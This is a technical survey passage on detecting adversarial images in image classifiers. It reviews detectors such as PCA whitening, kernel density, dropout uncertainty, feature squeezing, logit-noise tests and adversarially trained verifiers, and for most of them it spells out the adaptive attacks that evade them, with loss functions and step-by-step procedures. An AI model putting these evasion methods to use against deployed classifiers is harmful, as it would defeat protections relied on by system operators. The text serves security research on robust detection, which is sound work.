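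Keeping the parameters secret offered little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained a copy of Grosse's network on each half, one for the attacker and one for the defender. Images designed to fool the attacker's copy also fooled the defender's 98% of the time. Undefended networks had the same transfer rate, and the defence raised the mean distortion of these images only from 5.1 to 5.3.

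### Principal components and MNIST's blank borders

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a collection of images varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it has 784 components. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation across the training images, so a small shift in a direction where natural images barely vary becomes a large number.

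Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, scored MNIST digits by the variance of their whitened components from the 700th onwards. This score detected both attacks they tried with an AUROC of 1.00. Every fast gradient image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images. They then tried to evade their own detector by constraining the attack to keep the score within one standard deviation of that average. This produced no adversarial digits, but they warned that future attacks might evade the detector.

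Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the pixels along the image border. Each digit sits in the middle of a 28-by-28 frame, so these pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last components consist mainly of border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack changes pixels all over the image and leaves some border pixels slightly above 0. Whitening divides these small changes by the components' tiny standard deviations, which makes them enormous. If a component has a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁵, for example, a shift of 0.01 becomes 10 trillion standard deviations.

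The detector was in effect checking whether the border was blank. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images when they repeated the comparison on that dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported AUROCs of 0.93 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10, but against simpler attacks, which probably change images in more detectable ways.

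Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by changing only the earlier components. The later ones keep their values from the original image, so the score does not change. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images of this kind, so evasive images existed even though Hendrycks and Gimpel's search had failed to find them. The search probably failed because its constraint was so sensitive to tiny changes at the border that gradient descent could make no progress.

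Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, give the classifier only the first K PCA components of each input, so an attacker's changes to the other components have no effect. They report that an attacker who knows about the defence may need to make changes up to five times as large, and that the defence usually lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 2%. They acknowledge that it does not completely solve the problem.

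Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, with K between 9 and 784. Attacks needed nearly three times as much distortion when the classifier kept 25 components as when it kept all 784. But these classifiers discard the spatial arrangement of the pixels, so they cannot be convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, which look for local patterns. An undefended convolutional network was more accurate (99.5% compared with about 97%) and harder to attack. The reduction had looked useful because it was tested on an unusually weak kind of network, and it added no robustness when Carlini and Wagner converted the reduced images back into pixels and gave them to a convolutional network.

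Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to a late layer of an ImageNet network. Some adversarial images had values 5 or 10 standard deviations from normal on the last principal components. A detector based on these components was over 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it because the components have almost no effect on the label. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore remove the abnormal values without weakening the attack.

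The chosen detector calculates statistics such as the extremes and quartiles of each convolutional layer's output. It then runs a cascade of simple classifiers, one for each layer. Each stage accepts images that clearly look normal and passes the rest to the next, so the cascade flags an image only if no stage accepts it. The detector's AUROC was 0.907 on one ImageNet network.

Against Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack, the first stage of Li and Li's cascade caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST, with a false alarm rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 40%. Carlini and Wagner report that the full cascade flagged 92% of natural MNIST images and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 images. Those two figures may overstate the false alarm rate of Li and Li's cascade, which rejects an image only if every stage flags it. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image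 if any stage flags it, so false alarms accumulate. Under Li and Li's rule, however, the full cascade can never catch more attacks than its first stage, which did poorly on both datasets.

### Comparing batches of images

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for whole batches of inputs. They reasoned that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training data, because the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. Their test uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are within each of two batches with how similar they are across the batches. The defender can judge whether the difference is unusually large by shuffling the images between the batches many times and counting how often the shuffled batches differ by at least as much.

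In experiments on an MNIST network, the test detected the difference every time with 50 fast gradient images or 100 JSMA images. Carlini and Wagner's attack evaded the same test with a batch of 100 MNIST images, and even with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Carlini and Wagner report no attack adapted to this method, and an attacker would hardly need one, since the unadapted attack already evades it.

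In theory, a test like this can detect any difference between two distributions if the batches are large enough. But this version compares images pixel by pixel, and a well-chosen attack changes the pixels very little. The diffusion-based detector that Zhang, Liu and colleagues later developed applies the same measure to gradients, which respond more strongly to such changes. Even a successful batch test would not identify which images are adversarial, and Grosse and colleagues found that attackers could make detection harder by mixing adversarial images with normal ones.

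### Low density among features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two scores. One is based on the idea that if a network labels an altered truck "cat", the image's features should still be unlike those of real cats. For an image x with predicted label t, the kernel density is

K(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the n training images xᵢ of class t, φ gives the features in the last hidden layer, and σ controls how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The suspiciousness score is −log K(x).

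Feinman and colleagues used a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changes few pixels but changes them a lot, and found that 92.4% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images had lower density than their originals. When Carlini and Wagner used the version that minimises L2 distance, 80% of the adversarial images had higher density than their originals, so a detector that flags low density can hardly work against that version. The mean L2 distortion in Feinman and colleagues' test was 2.70, more than ten times what the L2 attack typically needs on CIFAR-10. The low density they found may therefore have been a sign of large changes rather than of adversarial images in general.

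The score did detect the ordinary attack on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner designed an adaptive one. Its detection penalty is

ℓ_D(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − m, 0),

where m is the median suspiciousness score of the training images. The penalty reaches zero when the adversarial image looks no more suspicious than the median training image. A defender who lowered the threshold far enough to catch such an image would also flag about half of the training images.

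A network with a single feature shows how the search works. Suppose class t has two training images, with feature values of 4 and 5, and σ is 1. Each image has a density of (1 + e⁻¹)/2 = 0.684 and a score of 0.38, so m is 0.38. The attacker has already found an image that the network labels t, but its feature value is 3.

| Feature value | Density K | Suspiciousness score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
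| 3 | 0.193 | 1.64 | 1.26 |
| 3.5 | 0.442 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.38 | 0 |

The gradient of the penalty shows how to change the pixels so that the feature value rises from 3 towards 4. The distance term keeps the image close to the original, and ℓ keeps the label wrong. In a real network, the same calculation runs over all the features in the last hidden layer.

The attack has two phases. The attacker first runs the ordinary attack to get an image with the wrong label, then starts from that image and minimises the full expression. Each phase can use a different value of c. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images instead of all of them.

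The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, but it nearly doubled the mean distortion, and people could begin to notice the changes. The attack worked equally well, with the same distortion, without the defender's data, when the defender used 95% of the training set and the attacker estimated the density from the remaining 5%.

### Dropout, and an attack that failed at first

Feinman and colleagues' other score measures how much a network's predictions vary when dropout switches off some of its units at random. Dropout is normally used only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. If it stays on afterwards, the same image can produce a different output on each run. Predictions should vary little for natural images but might vary more for adversarial images, which may depend on details of the full network.

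The uncertainty U(x) is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across runs, computed as the average squared length of the output vectors minus the squared length of their average. Suppose half the runs give two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other half give 70% and 30%. The average squared length is 0.70 and the squared length of the average is 0.68, so U is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner ran the network 30 times on each image and used 0.02 as the threshold on MNIST. This caught 96% of fast gradient and JSMA images at a false alarm rate below 1%.

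In Feinman and colleagues' own tests, an attack that continued well past the point where the label changed raised the network's uncertainty for only 4% of CIFAR-10 images. The network was usually more certain about the altered image than about the original, so they relied on the density score to catch such cases.

Against Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack, dropout was the best of the ten methods on CIFAR-10. It caught 95% of the adversarial images there and 75% on MNIST. For their first adaptive attack, they reused the method that had defeated Gong's detector and added an extra class with the logit

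(1 + U(x) − τ) · max Z(x),

where τ is the detection threshold. This logit is the largest exactly when U exceeds τ, so the formula correctly describes what the attacker has to avoid. Yet the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images.

Dropout would have looked fairly robust if Carlini and Wagner had not investigated why the attack failed. They found that the search was getting stuck even though evasive images existed. U is calculated from softmax probabilities rather than logits, so its gradient varies enormously in size and no single value of c works.

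They solved the problem by removing U from the attack altogether. U is small when every random version of the network gives nearly the same output, so they fixed K random dropout patterns, which gave K ordinary networks with logits Z₁, …, Z_K, and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)),

where ℓⱼ is the usual loss for network j. Each loss falls as its network moves towards the target label t. An image that fools enough of these networks will probably also fool versions with new random patterns, and their agreement keeps U low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Nothing about the detector had changed between the two attacks, which is one reason why Carlini and Wagner urge designers to look for a good loss function before they call a defence robust.

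Blurring was much easier to defeat. Li and Li had suggested replacing each pixel of a detected image with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. After blurring, the network's top five guesses included the correct label for 73.0% of adversarial ImageNet images, up from almost 0, compared with 86.5% for the untouched originals. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, blurring corrected 80% of adversarial images that the network had only just misclassified. But this blur is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an attacker can treat it as the network's first layer and attack the combination. This attack required no more distortion than attacking the network alone.

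### How much harder the defences made the attack

The adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded, so the defences differ mainly in how much distortion they forced the attacker to add. The table gives mean L2 distortions from Carlini and Wagner's tests. The last column shows how far each pixel value would move, as a share of its range, if the attacker spread the change evenly.

| Defence | Images | Distortion without it | Distortion with it | Even change per value |
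|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 8% |
| Gong, separate detector | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 8% |
| Feinman, kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 14% |
| Feinman, dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 13% |
| Metzen, inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 0.4% |
| Feinman, dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | 2% |

Evading kernel density detection required the most distortion on MNIST, but the detector was useless on CIFAR-10, so results on handwritten digits are a poor guide to results on photographs. Dropout raised the required distortion about fivefold on CIFAR-10, the largest relative increase. Carlini and Wagner judged that the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals, though they report no survey of viewers. Extra distortion also matters little to attackers who have no human observer to fool.

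The larger change needed to defeat dropout could matter if something else limits how much an attacker can alter the image. An L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, for example, would allow the average attack on an undefended network but not the average attack on one protected by dropout.

Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten defences they did not completely break. It seems to work better because the attacker doesn't know which random version of the network will process the image. The adversarial image therefore has to fool many versions at once, much as it would have to fool an unfamiliar network in a black-box attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images that transfer between networks need about four times as much distortion as those that don't. In 2017 they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for research, especially if researchers could find a way to stop adversarial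 images from transferring.

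## Scoring how much the answer changes when the input is disturbed

Dropout, the hardest of the ten early detectors to defeat, disturbs the network at random and measures how much the predictions vary. A related group of scores disturbs the image instead and measures how much the network's output changes. The reasoning is that attacks with a small budget often stop soon after the label changes. An altered photograph of a truck may then lie in a small region that the network labels "cat", surrounded by a much larger "truck" region, and a little noise, blur or compression can push it back into the "truck" region. Networks tolerate random noise well on natural images, so a real photograph of a cat should keep its label.

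### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify each image and check whether the network's answer changes. They use three kinds of squeezer:

- Bit depth reduction allows each pixel fewer possible values. To keep n bits, it multiplies the value by 2ⁿ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁿ − 1 again. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so a dark pixel that an attacker has raised from 0.1 to 0.4 goes back to 0.
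- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small square of pixels, which removes isolated specks.
- Non-local smoothing averages each small patch with similar patches from a wider area.

The score for one squeezer ranges from 0 to 2 and is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing. If squeezing changes the probability of "cat" from 90% to 20% and the probability of "truck" from 10% to 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Different squeezers work against different attacks, so the detector takes the largest score. The designer sets the threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of natural images score above it, which requires no examples of attacks.

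Xu and colleagues tested the detector on up to eleven attacks, none of them adapted to it:

| Images | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The combination of squeezers was chosen because it did best against these same attacks, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. The thresholds show that squeezing suits handwritten digits much better than photographs. Squeezing barely changes the network's answer for most natural digits, but about 5% of natural CIFAR-10 photographs score above 1.14, which is a drastic change.

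On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack but only 21% from the older fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that it misses the older attack's images because their pixels are changed by larger amounts. Rounding to five bits leaves steps of 1/31, so a shift of 1/255 changes the rounded value of only about one pixel in eight, while a shift of 8/255 changes nearly all of them.

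An attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing how the detector works. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, changing it only by raising κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead.

| κ | Misclassified and undetected | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
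| 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Xu and colleagues had tested only a margin of κ = 10. A larger margin moves the image deeper into the wrong class, where squeezing no longer pushes it out. At κ = 50, the L2 distortion is still below 1.74, the distortion from changing every value by 8/255, but the largest change to any one value averages 0.13, about four times 8/255.

Warren He and colleagues (2017) added the squeezing score to the attacker's loss and reported a 100% success rate on MNIST against an early version of the detector. Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their final version, where it succeeded 68% of the time with no limit on the size of the changes. When they clipped the changes to an L-infinity budget of 0.3, success fell to 1%, but this is a weak test because an attacker who searched within the budget from the start might succeed more often. When the detector chose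 its cutoff between black and white at random, the unlimited attack's success fell from 68% to 17%. Optimising the attack against three cutoffs at once raised it to about 47%.

### Noise and the gaps between logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, look at how noise changes the gaps between logits, which can reveal an attack even if the label stays the same. They argue that common attacks find changes that work only for one exact set of pixel values, so noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class. For an image x with predicted label y, and for every other class k, their test computes

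g_k(x) = average over noise η of [(z_k(x + η) − z_y(x + η)) − (z_k(x) − z_y(x))].

The test measures how much each other class gains on the predicted class when noise is added to the image. It subtracts the average gain for natural images with the same pair of classes and divides by the standard deviation of those gains. If the result for any class exceeds that pair's threshold, the test flags the image and proposes the class that exceeds its threshold by the most as the true label.

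Suppose an altered image of a truck has logits of 9 for "cat" and 6 for "truck", and adding noise changes these to 7 and 7.5 on average. The truck logit goes from 3 behind the cat logit to 0.5 ahead, a gain of 3.5. If the gain for natural cat images averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, this image's gain is 6 standard deviations above that average.

Roth and colleagues report detecting 99% of projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, at a false alarm rate below 1%. Their method also recovered the correct label for most attacked images, which raised accuracy on them to 92%. They report the same detection rate on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. They also claimed that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". The aware attacker they tested averaged the loss over noisy copies of the image to find changes that survive noise.

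Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why that attack is the wrong one. They split the statistic into two parts, g_k = s₁ + s₂:

- s₁ is the average of z_k(x + η) − z_y(x + η), which is high if noise tends to change the label to k.
- s₂ is z_y(x) − z_k(x), which is high if the network strongly prefers its label when there is no noise.

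In the truck example, s₁ is 0.5 and s₂ is 3. If the attacker instead pushes the "cat" logit 30 ahead and noise reduces its lead to 20, then s₁ is −20, s₂ is 30 and the gain is 10. The noise doesn't change the label, but the image is even more suspicious than before. The test can therefore catch overconfident images that get past feature squeezing. An attack that averages over noise lowers s₁ but leaves s₂ abnormally high. If the attacker makes the smallest possible change instead, s₂ stays low, but the image is so close to the boundary that s₁ is high.

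An image evades the test if its confidence and its resistance to noise are both ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues made such images by choosing a natural image x_t from another class and minimising ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², the squared distance between the logits of the adversarial image x′ and those of x_t. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the attack always fooled the classifier, and Roth's test caught only 17% of the images. A version of the test with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because ten times as many comparisons require looser thresholds to avoid false alarms. When the attackers also matched the logits under noise, the detection rate was 0%.

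### Retraining the detector on the new attacks

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently devised a similar attack, which they call logit mimicry. They average the logits of natural images in each class, with and without noise. The attack then searches for an altered image whose logits, with and without noise, are close to the averages for the target class.

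They also tried to build a better detector by replacing Roth's formula with a small neural network, trained on the logits of natural and attacked images, again with and without noise. Mimicry defeated this network too, so they retrained it on mimicry images and attacked it again, this time adding the detector's own loss to the search. Finally, they repeated the attack and retraining 25 times, with 1,000 new adversarial images in each round. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false alarm rate, with a budget of 8/255. Every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

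| Detector | Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roth's test | Ordinary | 99.9% |
| Roth's test | Averaged over noise | 48.8% |
| Roth's test | Logit mimicry | 2.2% |
| Network trained on ordinary attacks | Logit mimicry | 1.6% |
| Network retrained on mimicry | Logit mimicry | 62.7% |
| Network retrained on mimicry | Adapted to this detector | 1.7% |
| Network retrained for 25 rounds | Logit mimicry | 83.1% |
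| Network retrained for 25 rounds | Adapted to this detector | 2.9% |

Rates below 5% mean that the detectors flagged adversarial images less often than natural ones. After each round of retraining, the detector recognised the attacks it had already seen, but a new search still found images that it accepted. Roth and colleagues' claim about informed attackers was also fragile against the attack they had proposed, which averages over noise. At a 1% false alarm rate and the noise level used in the table, this attack cut detection to 3.6%, although a test with ten times as much noise still caught 58%.

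Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence comes from small detectors attached to one ordinary network, where an attacker can produce almost any logits with a change of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another class's logits is much harder when the classifier has been trained to resist attacks, and they do not determine how well Roth's test would work on such a classifier.

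### Attacking the input again

Another way to disturb an image is to attack it and count the steps until its label changes, which is called attack as detection. The count should be higher the further the image lies from a decision boundary. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) treats a high count as suspicious, because theoretical work suggests that natural images in high-dimensional spaces nearly always lie close to a boundary, while an attacker who wants an image to keep its label under noise has to move it away from one.

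Their detector therefore requires an image to resist noise and to be easy to attack. It measures three quantities:

1. The change in the class probabilities when Gaussian noise is added, as the sum of absolute differences.
2. The number of gradient steps needed to give the image a chosen different label.
3. The number of gradient steps needed to give it any different label.

It rejects the image if any of these exceeds its threshold. Yu and colleagues expected the requirements to conflict for an attacker, and their first experiment on ImageNet supported this. Ordinary adversarial images were as easy to attack again as natural ones, but the noise test detected them. When the attacker optimised for resistance to noise, the noise test stopped working after about 100 steps of the search. At about the same point, the number of steps needed to attack the images again began to rise above the normal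 range.

They then wrote an adaptive attack with four terms in its loss. One term pushes the image toward the wrong label and another toward stability under noise. The other two push it to a point where a single gradient step would nearly change its label, so that it passes both step counts. With a large L-infinity budget of 0.1, this attack fooled the ImageNet classifier nearly every time. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the detector caught at least 49% of the images in every version of the attack, while feature squeezing caught almost none.

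The parts of the detector complemented each other in these tests. When the search took small steps, the noise test caught 58.5% of the images and the count of steps to a chosen label caught 20.5%. With larger steps, the noise test caught 6.6% and the step count caught 72.4%. Attackers who did not know about the detector fared much worse. At a budget of 0.03, it caught 97.6% of their images with a 5% false alarm rate.

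The detector was impractical even before anyone found a better attack. At the 20% false alarm rate, it would flag 200,000 of every million natural images. Each natural image took about five seconds to check, so a million would take about 58 days on the same hardware. The detector also did worse on CIFAR-10, where the classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise. Yu and colleagues advise against using it where natural images do not meet both conditions.

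### An image that meets both conditions

Yu and colleagues saw that one of the four competing terms in the loss stayed high, and took this as a sign that the conditions exclude each other. It could equally mean that the loss was hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a search could minimise all four terms at once.

Yu and colleagues' code also implemented projected gradient descent incorrectly. With an L-infinity budget, the standard method uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every step has the same size. The code used the gradient itself, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the network is confident. Their step count therefore partly measured confidence instead of distance to the boundary. The same error weakened the attacks they used for testing.

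Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss and looked for a suitable image on the straight line between the original and a confidently misclassified version of it:

1. Run 100 steps of standard projected gradient descent to get an adversarial image x′ with high confidence.
2. Mix it with the original image x to get αx′ + (1 − α)x, starting with α = 0.5.
3. If the mixture resists noise but takes too many steps to attack, reduce α to move it towards the boundary. If it is easy to attack but does not resist noise, increase α.
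4. Halve the range of possible α each time, and stop when the mixture passes both tests. If a mixture fails both, start again with a new x′.

This attack stayed within Yu and colleagues' own perturbation budgets. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have done better with standard gradient steps, but they did not test that version.

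A simple calculation suggests why suitable images are so easy to find. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, the amount that Yu and colleagues' ImageNet classifier could tolerate. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has an L2 length of about 39. But nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, and it typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. An image at a distance of 0.3 will therefore keep its label about 99.9% of the time under noise, yet an attack with an L2 length just above 0.3 will change the label. An image can thus resist noise while lying close to a boundary, and the attacker only has to move it the right distance past the boundary.

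The two-condition detector still has an advantage over a test of noise alone, because it blocks the easy attack of pushing an image as deep into the wrong class as the budget allows. That attack was enough to defeat feature squeezing. But the thresholds must let natural images pass both tests, so the detector's security depended on attackers failing to find adversarial images that also pass. Attackers can find such images with a binary search.

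### Decision consistency and softmax confidence

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, test a newer version of the idea, the Decision Consistency Framework. It makes six mildly altered copies of an image: rotated by 2 degrees, brightened by 10%, given 10% more contrast, blurred, compressed as a JPEG, and with a little noise. As a suspiciousness score, it is

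s(x) = ½(1 − L) + ½D,

where L is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average absolute change in confidence. If one copy in six changes label and confidence changes by 0.12 on average, the score is about 0.14.

Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent, without accounting for the detector. The table gives AUROCs for separating natural from attacked images.

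| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Decision consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Decision consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Confidence does worse than chance because the detector treats low confidence as suspicious. The attack keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so the network gives the wrong answer with very high confidence. Treating high confidence as suspicious instead would give an AUROC of 0.977 at a budget of 8/255 and beat every other score in that column. This reversed rule would still be a poor defence, since an attacker could stop the search at an ordinary level of confidence.

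Decision consistency gets worse as the budget grows, presumably because stronger attacks move images deeper into the wrong class, where mild changes no longer affect the label. Embedding drift, which measures how far the same six changes move the network's features, does better at every budget. It can register a disturbance too small to change the label. Mahalanobis distance needs no altered copies and overtakes decision consistency at the largest budget.

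Decision consistency was slightly worse than plain confidence at detecting ordinary mistakes on natural images, with an average AUROC of 0.904 on these networks compared with 0.920, and it requires seven passes through the network instead of one. Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that helps explain this. If a disturbance moves the logits by a vector Δ, the label can change only if the top logit's lead over the next one is at most √2 · ‖Δ‖. With a lead of 5, for example, the label cannot change if the logits move by less than about 3.5. Consistency can therefore reveal more than the lead itself only if disturbances move the logits differently for right and wrong answers. Among natural images with similar leads, how far the logits moved predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.515.

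Noise and attacks can give a wrong answer a large lead over the other answers, which blurring may then undo. On images corrupted by noise, consistency under blurring, used alone, detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the size of the lead. But when Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence, detection on noisy images improved noticeably only if the training data included other kinds of noise.

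They also ran an adaptive attack on four of the networks. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus λ times a penalty for instability under the six changes.

| Budget | λ | Attack success | AUROC of decision consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

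The detector's AUROCs are very poor at λ = 5, but more than 90% of those attacked images did not fool the classifier, so their stability helped the attacker little. The results at λ = 1 and a budget of 8/255 are more worrying, because the attack succeeded 86% of the time and the detection AUROC fell to 0.67. Kalita and Singh do not report a joint success rate.

Kalita and Singh observe that this attack can fool the model or stay stable but rarely does both, much as Yu and colleagues had found with their own attack. The penalty's formula could also explain this. It rewards agreement between the altered copies and the image's current label. At the start of the search, that label is the correct one, so the penalty works against the attack, and at λ = 5 it may keep most images from leaving the correct class. An attacker could avoid this conflict by choosing a wrong label in advance and rewarding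 agreement with that label instead. Kalita and Singh tried only this one objective, with 20 steps, and don't claim that the detector is robust.

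## Detectors trained or certified to withstand attack

Designers usually finish a detector before anyone seriously attacks it, and the attacks usually succeed. One response is to run an adaptive attack throughout training, so that the detector learns from inputs that get past it. Hosseini and colleagues did a crude version of this when they retrained a small detector, attached to an ordinary classifier, for 25 rounds. Another response is to prove that no change within the perturbation budget can make a given input look normal. Such a proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within that budget.

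### Training against an adaptive attacker

Adversarial training is a minimax problem. For a network g with weights φ, the designer looks for

min over φ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of CE(g(x′), y) ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The attacker chooses the altered image x′ to make the loss as large as possible, and the designer chooses weights that keep this worst case small. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. If the search misses the worst images, the network never trains on them.

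Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, apply this idea to a detector. They leave the classifier f unchanged and train a second network, the verifier g, which starts as a copy of f. The suspiciousness score is 1 minus the probability that g gives to the label chosen by f. A round of training on a photograph of a truck works like this:

1. With both networks fixed, the attack picks a wrong label r, say "cat". It takes seven PGD steps, within a budget of 8/255, to minimise CE(f(x′), r) − CE(g(x′), y) + 0.05 · G(x′, r). The first term pushes the classifier towards "cat" and the second pushes the verifier away from "truck". G is a penalty for internal activations that differ from the "signature" of cats, a set of up to 256 activations that best distinguish real cats from attacked images labelled "cat".
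2. Suppose the classifier now says "cat", and the verifier gives "cat" 70% and "truck" 20%. The score is only 0.3, so the image may well pass.
3. The designer updates the verifier's weights to reduce CE(g(x), y) + 1.5 · CE(g(x′), y) + 0.5 · KL. The middle term is about 2.4 for this image, and reducing it raises the verifier's probability for "truck". KL measures how far the verifier's answers on the unaltered image are from the classifier's.
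4. If later updates bring "cat" down to 25% on this image, its score rises to 0.75. The next attack starts afresh against the updated verifier.

The finished detector runs both networks once, without needing the signatures, and compares the score with a threshold for the predicted class. Each threshold is set so that about 5% of normal images exceed it.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs of objects. The bypass rate in the table is the share of attacks that the detector accepted, counting only attacks that fooled the classifier. This rate is close to the joint success rate because at least 96% of attacks fooled the classifier.

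| Images | AUROC, L-infinity attack | Bypass rate, L-infinity attack | Bypass rate, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 0.808 | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.799 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The L-infinity attack is an 80-step PGD search that targets both networks. Attacks of the same kind bypassed detectors based on confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and internal activations about 97% of the time or more, so the verifier is an improvement, but it still misses more than half of the attacks on every collection.

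Almost all of the improvement comes from the adaptive attacks in training. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's test on CIFAR-10, the full method had an AUROC of 0.817 under attack and was still bypassed 53.8% of the time. When they removed the adaptive attacks from training, the AUROC fell to 0.010 and the bypass rate rose to 99.8%. Removing the signatures instead made detection slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and a bypass rate of 51.1%, but it made the verifier less accurate on unaltered images.

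The poor L2 results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are partly due to the attacker's larger budget. The L2 limit was 3.0, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74 on a 32-by-32 image. The L2 attacker could therefore make any change allowed to the L-infinity attacker, and many others. STL-10 photographs are 96 by 96 pixels at full size, so the same L2 limit allows a much smaller change per value, which may explain why the detector did better there. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 2.7% of the L2 attack images at a 5% false alarm rate, less than random guessing would catch, even though its AUROC was 0.645.

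### Transfer to other attacks and classifiers

A detector trained on one attack may fail on another, as Grosse's early network did. Some newer detectors transfer better, at least between attacks that aren't designed to evade them. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a CLIP-style model to score an image's similarity to each of 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on. They then train a small network on 43 numbers that summarise these scores, including some that measure how the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

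After training only on PGD images, the detector had an AUROC between 0.901 and 0.998 on four other attacks, across three image datasets and three models. One of these attacks bends the image instead of adding a pattern to it. When the attacks also targeted the detector, its average AUROC was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, compared with 0.692 and 0.738 for nearest-neighbour distance. Both of the detector's averages were far below its results against attacks that didn't target it.

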